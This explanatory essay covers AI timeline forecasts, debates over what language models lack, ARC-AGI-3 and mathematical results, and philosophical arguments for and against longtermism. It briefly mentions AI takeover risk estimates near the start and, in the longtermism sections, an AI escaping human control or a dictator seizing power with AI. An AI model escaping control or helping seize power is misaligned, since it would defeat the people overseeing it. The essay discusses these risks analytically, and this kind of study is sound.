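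Christiano's revision is striking because he is the best-known defender of slow takeoff. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers proceed without precautions that slow them down. In a public lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he made the same comparison with mathematics as Patel, arguing that AI had brought the field more advances in October than it had seen in the previous decade.

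In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

### Forecasters who were not persuaded

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. He accepts that the findings are evidence about automating AI research, but argues that they don't show that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else, which is the step that people with long timelines mostly doubt.

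He also thinks AI caused less of the speed-up than METR estimated. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute used for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. According to one model, if experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

His calculation about productivity is the most telling. To explain a speed-up of about 1.6 times by AI's help alone, he had assumed that AI made each researcher seven times as fast. The same model implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its experimental computing power, than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues or 30 per cent of their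 computing power to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress, although he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI's researchers would still have had the older model.

OpenAI published that survey on 18 November, after the AI Futures Project had revised its dates. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in how fast its own models were improving. Google DeepMind's return to the frontier is also some evidence against the short forecasts. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind's reported automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's, so it seems to have caught up without an especially strong feedback loop.

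Mowshowitz thinks forecasters were right to shorten their timelines, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that people have begun to expect superintelligence that year. Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), expects superintelligence by 2030.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued with Kokotajlo about timelines. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that software alone will drive an intelligence explosion within three years. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50 per cent. They agreed that the difference was not huge, and that even a chance as low as Erdil's requires a plan that nobody yet has. Their predictions for the end of 2027 are much further apart. Kokotajlo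 expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed.

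## Whether current methods lack something essential

Extending a trend to 2027 or 2028 assumes that today's methods can sustain it. Several well-known researchers think they can't. They think large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, lack an ability that more chips and data won't supply, so they expect progress to stall short of AGI even if it is fast now. They disagree about which ability is missing, so different evidence would count against each view.

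### Four candidates for the missing ability

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, don't understand the physical world. To carry a full cup of coffee across a room, a system has to predict how a sharp turn will affect the coffee. A system with such a "world model" can also plan, by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the best. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) ("LLMs will not lead to human intelligence"), LeCun told an audience in Paris in September that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. His alternative, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), builds an internal representation of its surroundings. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to develop world models at his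 own company, AMI. If a language model could control a robot doing chores in homes it had never seen, after no more practice than a person needs, that would be strong evidence against his view.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers the lack of continual learning one of the main gaps in current models. A model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. It can use whatever it reads during a task, but it starts the next task from scratch unless someone saves notes for it. A new employee, by contrast, is much more useful after six months than on the first day. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) describes an interview in which Karpathy said that the "year of agents" would really take a decade, because he judges an agent as he would an employee or intern. This objection would fail if a model spent six months at a company and improved as much as a new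 hire, with no retraining by its developer.

Chollet thinks language models have stored skills but still need the ability to learn new ones. On his account, a model absorbs patterns for solving an enormous number of tasks and does well when one of them fits. More training adds more patterns, but the model still fails at tasks unlike any in its training. He made this argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2024. A model that learned unfamiliar tasks from as little experience as a person needs would be evidence against it.

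Marcus objects that the models generalise unreliably, so success on one problem is a poor guide to success on the next. He has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly. A rule such as "the door opens only if the player holds the key" covers every door, whereas a network trained on examples may fail on a door of an unusual colour. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) proposes as a test the ten tasks on which he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet at the end of 2024. As far as he knew in September, no AI had managed any of them. Consistent success on many kinds of open-ended work would count against his view even if a model failed some of the ten.

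### How the ARC tests work

Chollet designed the ARC tests to separate learning from stored skill. Each task in the first two versions has a few pairs of small coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to extend each line until it hits a wall. Each task has its own rule and needs only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry. Official scores depend on unpublished tasks, so memorised answers are of little use.

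The best score on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, rose from 3 per cent in May 2025 to 95 per cent in September 2026, though the second figure is OpenAI's own. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Chollet said in advance, in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

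The scores measure efficiency as well as success. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI takes 20, the AI gets (10/20)², or 25 per cent, for that level. Using fewer actions than the person earns no bonus. An AI that finished every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline would score 63 per cent. But the formula doesn't explain the very low scores at launch. The organisers planned to stop each AI at five times the human number of actions, so even the slowest success would earn 4 per cent. The best launch result, on the organisers' revised figures, was 0.5 per cent, so that model can't have finished more than an eighth of the test.

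### Acquired, engineered around or badly measured

In July, OpenAI argued that the test had understated its models' ability because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled when OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary.

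ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the next model with both kinds of harness:

| Model and games | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden games | 7.8% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden games, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden games, no reasoning | 35.2% | 96.7% |

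Astra's best result, 99.9 per cent, came at the "high" reasoning setting with OpenAI's context management. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare this figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 per cent and Astra's 62.7 per cent, which came from the same harness and hidden games. That is still an eightfold rise between two successive models.

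Bad measurement therefore hid some of the models' ability, but the models also improved a lot. A person who forgot every plan after each move would play badly too, and keeping a record of one's thoughts gives no hint about how a particular game works. By contrast, a harness hand-made for one game only works around the problem. Before launch, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 such a harness for a known game, and the model scored 97.1 per cent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one.

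Training is harder to rule out as an explanation. A developer could build thousands of similar games for a model to practise on, and a high score on hidden games would then show less about learning from scratch. *Thoughts on Francois Chollet's belief that LLMs are far away*, an early reply to the 2024 interview, predicted that ARC would fall soon and guessed that models struggled mainly because their training data had too few visual puzzles. The prediction was right, but if the models improved by training on more puzzles, Chollet could say that they had merely stored another skill. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so they can't settle this.

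While playing, Astra wrote itself notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, which control moved which part, and which moves to make next. When researchers let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for moving guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened. With OpenAI's context management, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and acknowledges that it did not.

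This counts against any general claim that language models can't form a model of an unfamiliar world or plan with it. LeCun can fairly answer that these worlds are small grids with fixed rules, no friction or spills, and no uncertainty about what an action will do. Marcus calls the symbolic notes "extraordinarily vindicating", and they do support his view that symbols help. But if a model trained by ordinary methods learned to write such notes for itself, he was wrong that the method lacked them. He says the key question now is how robust the ability is.

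Other systems also do better with symbols. The winning entry in ARC Prize (2026)'s first milestone contest was a small language model that played the games by writing and running Python. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that reproduce the example grids. It solved 13 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's public tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with a neural system, it reached 32 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, more than either scored alone. These results support hybrids as a cheap method, but Astra's scores make it hard to argue that developers must build the symbolic part by hand.

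Astra's results do little to weaken Karpathy's objection. Astra learned each game within minutes or hours by carrying its notes forward, but the test doesn't require a player to build up expertise over months.

ARC Prize calls the result a step change but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed goals and predictable rules, which much human work lacks. The foundation is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement as subjects for its next test. It said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which weakens any charge that it is now changing its standard.

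### How Chollet's timeline shortened

In 2024, Chollet thought language models were a dead end. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet recalls Chollet's claim that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because language models had drawn money away from other approaches. Chollet also told Patel that a high score on the original ARC test might change his mind. According to TwinMind's summary, *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI*, a score of 80 per cent, about what an average person gets, could indicate AGI. He would have preferred that score to come from a model not trained on material made to anticipate the test.

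OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, came close to that mark in December 2024 and passed it when OpenAI let it use far more computing power. Chollet accepted that it could adapt to new tasks, which earlier GPT models could not do. In interviews during 2025, he cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. In 2026 he spoke of the early 2030s, which is roughly the same date. He could shorten his estimate without giving up his original diagnosis because he regards reasoning models as a new method, not larger versions of the old one. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) presents him as still trying to build intelligence from first principles instead of scaling what already works.

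### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a stronger test than any benchmark of whether a model is relying on memorised answers, because they have no known solutions to memorise. They are also the obvious next test now that models score near the maximum on the benchmarks. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5 per cent at launch in July 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent.

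Language models produced their first fairly famous result in May 2026, on a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution concerned a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

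In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a count of 377, most of them from a single prompt, while Understanding AI counts 706. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A list of successes also doesn't show how often the model failed. To measure that, someone would have to choose a set of open problems and a budget in advance and report every attempt.

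The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found the proof with Claude, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic axioms. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things:

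- The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent tools.
- The proof is valid, according to several checkers written in different programming languages.

The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge also claims a more general one. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that by early December no human fully understood the argument, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether its million-dollar prize could be awarded for work done largely by AI. A rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, runs to 940 pages and is still a draft with known problems.

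Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that about five weeks before the proof was announced, the leading mathematician Terence Tao said the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof in 2035. Even experts can therefore be far wrong about whether current methods will solve a problem.

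In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) thinks people are reading too much into the proof. He stresses that a brilliant mathematician guided Claude for months. The proof also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics with no counterpart in medicine or business. He compares the result to Deep Blue, the chess computer whose 1997 victory over Kasparov led to little else.

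He is right about the guidance, but it doesn't account for the whole result. Alpöge chose the approach, an adaptation of a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, but says that Claude then "far outpaced" him and that he isn't yet expert in the parts it worked out. Deep Blue is also a poor comparison because it could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software.

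Marcus's point about checking is harder to answer, and Yudkowsky makes nearly the same one. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he fears includes making better AI, whereas Marcus concludes that the success won't spread to biology, business or robotics. Both could be right for some years if AI becomes superhuman wherever a computer can check the answer and stays unreliable elsewhere. That would disappoint investors, but it wouldn't rule out the narrow acceleration in AI research that Cunningham and colleagues consider likely.

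Some philosophers deny that AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has advanced mathematics at all. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written argument at 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that his original figure of 250,000 was a joke. This is a serious objection to calling the result good mathematics, but a much weaker objection to the claim that AI can find true answers where people had failed for more than 160 years.

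### A method that fails and a breakthrough with no date

A critic who argues that AGI is far away because language models can't become AGI must also assume that nobody will find the missing method soon. LeCun is awkward to cite in support of that assumption, since he runs a company that is trying to find the method. Chollet's case shows how much the assumption matters. He could have been right in 2024 that larger models of the same kind would never learn new tasks well, and his predicted date for AGI still moved five years closer, because developers changed how the models worked.

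Not knowing when a breakthrough will come is different from knowing that it will come late. Suppose, purely for illustration, that researchers have the same chance every year of making each breakthrough they need, that they look for all of them at once, and that AGI follows immediately:

| Breakthroughs needed | At 10% a year each: median wait | Chance within 3 years | At 20% a year each: median wait | Chance within 3 years |
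|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 years | 27% | 3.1 years | 49% |
| 2 | 12 years | 7% | 5.5 years | 24% |
| 3 | 15 years | 2% | 7.1 years | 12% |

The number of missing pieces matters as much as the difficulty of each. Someone who accepts only Karpathy's objection has reason to expect AGI a few years later than the trends suggest, but still has to allow a sizeable chance that it comes soon. Someone who thinks AI also needs physical understanding and reliable generalisation, and that each requires a separate discovery, can reasonably treat AGI within three years as unlikely.

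The yearly chance also depends on how fast research goes. If AI let researchers try new ideas twice as fast, a 10 per cent chance would become 19 per cent, which is almost the difference between the two halves of the table. AI may speed up that kind of work less than it speeds up engineering, as Lambert argues, so the increase could be much smaller.

A missing breakthrough would also make it harder to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Trend lines can't measure progress on an idea nobody has had, and whoever found it would already have the data centres that companies built for language models. So even if critics are right that current methods lack an essential ability, there might be little warning before someone supplies it.

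## Longtermism and very small probabilities

If a breakthrough could be decades away and still come with little warning, how much to prepare depends partly on how much weight a small or distant chance of catastrophe deserves. Longtermists give it a lot of weight because so many people could live after us. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make the best-known version of this argument in *The case for strong longtermism*. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, which they define as everything from about a century ahead, and does much more good there than in the near future.

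The standard case for longtermism is about how a society or a donor should spend money meant to do good, and which career a person should choose. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, note that this case covers only a small set of risks and choices. Someone can accept it and still ignore the far future when voting on a new bypass.

### The four premises

1. A benefit matters equally whenever it occurs.
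2. The expected number of future people is enormous.
3. Some things that people can do now would predictably make the far future better.
4. People should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

The first premise is a moral claim. The Effective Altruism Forum post *strong longtermism is simply correct* illustrates it with a shard of glass that will cut a child's foot. Leaving the glass there seems about equally bad whether the child is alive now or will be born in a hundred years.

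For the second premise, Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The smallest is 100 trillion, which assumes ten billion lives a century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. The middle estimate is a million trillion. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the solar system would produce that figure. Their main estimate is a trillion trillion, and they think any reasonable figure is at least that high. Possible futures with very large populations contribute most to such averages. A 50 per cent chance that humanity has no future at all only halves the expected number of lives, but a 1 per cent chance of a trillion lives a century for 100 million years makes the smallest estimate a hundred times larger.

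The third premise faces a difficulty because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for conditions that last once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. Another is a world controlled by superintelligent AI, or by a dictator who used such AI to seize power. Software can copy itself and does not age, so such a regime might last as long as civilisation.

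### AI safety against malaria nets

Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on AI safety, which for them includes policy work as well as technical research, with one of the best ways of helping people now:

1. Nets that protect people from malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives.
2. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next century is at least 0.1 per cent. (The expert estimates they cite are mostly between 1 and 10 per cent.)
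3. Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent at least 1 per cent of those catastrophes.
4. The money would therefore lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000.
5. Since $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, it would lower the risk by one in a trillion.
6. One trillionth of 100 trillion lives is 100 lives.

They make similar calculations for pandemics and asteroids. The table gives the expected number of lives saved for every $100:

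| Spending | 100 trillion future lives | A million trillion | A trillion trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Malaria nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate, AI safety does 4,000 times better than the nets, and the other two do worse than the nets. Yet the scientific evidence is best for asteroids, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for AI. The large advantage in the AI row therefore comes from their guesses in steps 2 and 3.

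The comparison can involve two small probabilities. One is the chance that a given sum of money averts a catastrophe. The other is the chance that humanity spreads beyond the Earth or creates conscious digital minds, which the two larger population estimates require. A critic who dismisses space settlement as fantasy disputes only the second. If each $100 has a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting a catastrophe, AI safety saves as many expected lives per dollar as the nets once the future holds 25 billion lives, which takes 250 years at ten billion a century. The critic has more to gain by attacking steps 2 and 3.

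Greaves and MacAskill describe assumptions under which bed nets would save more lives per dollar than work on AI risk. If the future held 100 trillion lives, the risk from AI were 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of that risk, $100 spent on reducing it would save 0.001 lives in expectation. They call that combination of assumptions unreasonable but accept that other people dispute this.

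### Whether such small numbers mean anything

Barak (2022), in *Why I am not a longtermist*, doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of events decades away more precisely than to the nearest factor of ten. He argues that if someone averaged the risk estimates of 1,000 experts, what one of them had for breakfast could change the result by more than 0.001 per cent. For example, if one expert raised her estimate from 5 to 6 per cent, the average would rise by 0.001 percentage points, enough to cancel the whole effect that Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 billion. Barak prefers to describe such risks as "extremely likely", "possible" or "can't be ruled out".

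His objection is not decisive, because Greaves and MacAskill estimate the effect by multiplying a rough risk by a rough guess at the share of it that money could remove. It would be decisive if they had to detect the effect by comparing the total risk before and after. Similarly, if a seat belt removes a third of the risk of dying in a crash, a driver can see the point of wearing one without knowing that risk to six decimal places.

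Errors of the size Barak allows do not reverse the comparison either. If the estimates of the risk, the share prevented and the number of future lives are each ten times too high, the benefit of $100 spent on AI safety falls from 100 lives to 0.1 on the smallest population estimate. That is still four times the figure for nets. If each input is a hundred times too high, the benefit falls to 0.0001 lives, far below the figure for nets.

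People also often act on small, rough probabilities. Insurers price floods in places that have no record of one, and aircraft engineers guard against failures that no airliner has yet suffered. Greaves and MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They estimate that spending $1 billion would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by ten times that much. However, insurers and engineers can correct their estimates against long records of storms, crashes and broken parts. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes that research prevented, so these examples are no evidence that $1 billion would prevent one in a hundred.

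In *A case against strong longtermism* (2020), Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning, objects that the figure for nets comes from careful measurement and the figure for AI from guesswork. He wants people to compare guesses only with other guesses. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the estimate for nets contains subjective judgements too. Masrani's rule would also leave a government with no way to choose between buying nets and preparing for a disaster that has never happened. A better response to weak evidence is to demand a large margin before acting on it, and to check how much of that margin remains under more pessimistic guesses.

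### Masrani and Chugg on an open-ended future

Masrani's main argument, which he developed with his podcast co-host Ben Chugg, is that the expected number of future people is undefined. If he is right, the accuracy of the guesses is irrelevant.

Calculating an expected value requires dividing a total probability of 1 among all the possible futures. Masrani argues that there are infinitely many, since somebody might shout "one" tomorrow, or "two", or any other number. He compares them to an endless row of black and white balls. If the two colors alternate, half of the balls seem to be black, but if the same balls are rearranged with two black ones before each white one, two thirds seem to be black. Neither order is the correct one, so he concludes that if the black balls are futures in which humanity has died out, it makes no sense to ask how likely extinction is.

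The example shows that counting doesn't work for infinite sets, but there are other ways to assign probabilities. Someone could give "one" a probability of 1/2, "two" 1/4, "three" 1/8 and so on. These add up to 1, and the expected number is 2. Max Daniel, who replied on the forum, gave the example of a radioactive atom, which could decay at any of infinitely many moments, yet physicists can calculate the chance that it will do so in the next ten minutes.

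Daniel and the philosopher Elliott Thornley also said that the argument proves too much, since somebody could shout any number while a die is in the air, but the chance of rolling a four is still one in six. Cotton-Barratt added that expected values would be defined again if the universe had a limited size and lifespan. He thinks that long-term effects would still matter more than short-term ones if people artificially capped the size of the futures they considered. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate works much like a cap, because it gives no weight to populations larger than the Earth could support.

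In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Masrani answered with a harder case, the Pasadena game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, loses $2 on the second, wins $2.67 on the third and loses $4 on the fourth. Wins and losses keep alternating, and the amounts keep growing. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. Added in that order, the terms approach 0.69. If two negative terms follow each positive one, the same terms approach 0.35, and other orders can produce any total. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any action that might lead to playing it, such as ordering a pizza, however small the chance.

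The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues similarly in an essay for The Latecomer that if there is even a 0.001 per cent chance that our actions have infinitely many good and bad effects, giving $100,000 to fight malaria and burning the money to set fire to a neighbour's house have the same undefined value.

These cases reveal a fault in expected value theory, but it affects decisions about pizza as much as longtermism. Masrani avoids the problem by treating probabilities as tools that people may use wherever they are useful. He accepts that a longtermist could do the same and assume that the Pasadena game will never come up. He then asks for data, or a tested scientific theory, to support the longtermist's other assumptions. That demand is fair, but it repeats the earlier objection about evidence and doesn't depend on infinity.

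His other argument, which comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, is that the course of history depends on what people discover, and nobody can know that in advance. Someone living in 1200 could not have thought the internet unlikely, because the idea would never have occurred to her.

She could still have worked out that if a plague killed everyone, nobody would be left to invent anything. Longtermists need rough forecasts like this, about whether people will exist and roughly how many. The growth of knowledge is a bigger problem when they choose how to act on those forecasts. Greaves and MacAskill themselves imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. They respond by including a catch-all possibility, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", in the calculation. That allows for surprises,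 but it gives no reason to expect today's research to remain useful after them.

### Pascal's mugging

Even someone who trusts the probabilities may reject the fourth premise, that people should maximise expected value. The standard test is a story called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a million trillion lives in return. If you put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion, the expected gain is a million lives, so under the fourth premise you should hand over the wallet. If you then decide that the chance is a trillion times smaller, he can restore the expected gain by promising to save a trillion times as many lives.

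Masrani gave the forum his own version, in which a war over blueberries in the year 254,012,412 causes unlimited suffering. However unlikely his readers think the war is, he can imagine enough suffering to make them devote their lives to "Blueberry-Safety research". He says other research communities would reject the story as absurd without assigning it a probability.

Some good reasons to keep the wallet don't apply to AI safety. The stranger can name any figure he likes, so a bigger promise should make him less credible. His promise is also no likelier, as far as we can tell, than its opposite, that he will kill a million trillion people if he gets the wallet. By contrast, in an earlier survey of 352 AI researchers, the median answer for the risk of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI was 5 per cent. The chance that one donor prevents such a catastrophe is tiny only because each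 donor pays for so little of the work, just as one voter rarely decides an election. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, ten million people who gave $100 each would together lower the risk by one in 100,000, whereas giving the stranger more wallets would not make him more likely to keep his promise.

A single donor, though, faces odds like those in Greaves and MacAskill's own example of a choice that seems fanatical, which is to give up saving a thousand people for certain in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a million trillion. In their AI calculation, $100 buys exactly those odds. Giving $10,000 raises them to one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that few everyday decisions depend on odds like that. They suggest that the probabilities may be too small for individuals to act on but not for whole societies. Their main population estimate is also open to the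 mugging objection at any level of spending, because unlikely but gigantic futures account for nearly all of the expected lives.

Ignoring every small probability would be absurd too. If ten million drivers each ignored a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian, they would kill ten people on average. Greaves and MacAskill describe a more general problem, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas worked out in 2020. Someone who can save a thousand people for certain is offered a gamble that is 1 per cent less likely to succeed but would save a million times as many, then another gamble on the same terms, and so on. Each gamble looks better than the one before, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. Anyone who refuses the last gamble must either reject one of the steps, and say that no number of extra lives saved could make up for that 1 per cent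 drop, or deny that a series of improvements must end somewhere better than it began.

Giving up expected value would not necessarily defeat longtermism either. *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism* (2020), a reply to Masrani, found his worry about utopian politics reasonable but his criticism of expected value mistaken. In the forum discussion, its author considered a rule that judges each option by the most pessimistic probabilities one takes seriously. People who followed this rule would probably still be longtermists but would concentrate on preventing the worst futures.

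Nobody yet has a convincing rule that would let us refuse the mugger and still protect the pedestrians. Greaves and MacAskill conclude only tentatively that their argument survives, and they list this problem as one of its three weakest points, along with their cost estimates and cluelessness.

### Cluelessness about distant effects

Cluelessness is the inability to tell whether an action will make the far future better or worse, even on average. It is a problem for the third premise. Someone could accept that future people count equally, that there may be a vast number of them and that expected value is the right guide, and still have no idea how to help them.

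The mildest kind of uncertainty about long-term effects applies to everything people do. Going shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday slightly changes the traffic, which changes who meets whom and which children are born. After some centuries, the whole population is different. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects cancel out, because there is no reason to expect Tuesday's to be better than Wednesday's. AI safety research is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it would be too pessimistic to say that it is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

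Schwitzgebel replies that people can invent plausible reasons for almost anything over such long periods. To illustrate this, he gives two arguments whose conclusions he doesn't support. The first is for a nuclear war. Suppose the war has a 5 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, but otherwise frightens the survivors into lowering the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 per cent a century for the next 10,000 years. The war would then raise humanity's chance of lasting that long from 13.3 to 14 per cent. The second argument is that if people are bound to destroy themselves within 10,000 years and take many other species with them, dying out quietly now would leave the planet better off.

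He chose the numbers to make these examples work, and few people would think a lasting benefit from nuclear war as likely as he supposes. But Greaves and MacAskill's own account of AI contains a more realistic conflict. They fear both an AI that escapes human control and a dictator who hands power to an AI that shares his goals. Research that makes AI do what its owner intends reduces the first danger and could increase the second. Anyone who thinks these two effects are about the same size has a serious reason to feel clueless about how the research will affect the far future, even if it clearly helps people now.

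One can also express doubt as a range of probabilities. If the range runs from research that saves 100 lives per $100 to research that causes 100 deaths, neither the research nor the nets is the better choice. Greaves and MacAskill think a reasonable range would stay above 0.001 lives saved per $100, though they are less sure of this than of their claim that 0.001 would be unreasonable as a single estimate. They add that a society with no good option today could pay for research into what would help, or invest the money until somebody finds out. These options make their position hard to refute, but they only help if later governments or donors use the findings and the money well.

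A related worry is that the benefits won't last. Schwitzgebel supposes that an action's good effects have a 10 per cent chance of surviving each million years. After a billion years, the chance that they remain is 1 in 10 to the power of 1,000. This argument doesn't fit extinction, which is permanent. But he also cites work by Thorstad, who argues that preventing one catastrophe is worth less than longtermists think, because others may follow. Thorstad has since co-edited a book on longtermism with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

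The result of the AI calculation depends heavily on the extinction risk assumed for each century. If the risk is 2 per cent, surviving this century gives humanity about 50 more centuries on average, or 500 billion lives at ten billion a century. Spending $100 on AI safety then saves 0.5 lives, 20 times the figure for nets. If the risk is 20 per cent, it saves 0.05 lives, only twice the figure for nets. To reach even the smallest of the three population estimates, humanity would have to reduce its average risk to about 0.01 per cent a century and keep it there. Longtermists who think the present is unusually dangerous therefore also have to assume that the danger will soon pass.

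### Objections to the moral premise

None of the objections so far requires caring less about people in the year 10,000 than about our neighbours, but Barak does care less about them. Longtermists often compare distance in time with distance in space, and say that suffering is no less bad for being far away. Barak replies that we should care less about very distant events, especially those we cannot observe. Our actions might already affect trillions of conscious beings elsewhere in the universe, and he doesn't think we should organise our lives around them. One reader asked whether people on Jupiter would matter less than people on Earth. Barak's example is persuasive mainly because nobody knows whether the distant beings exist or how to help them, which is a problem with the third premise rather than the first.

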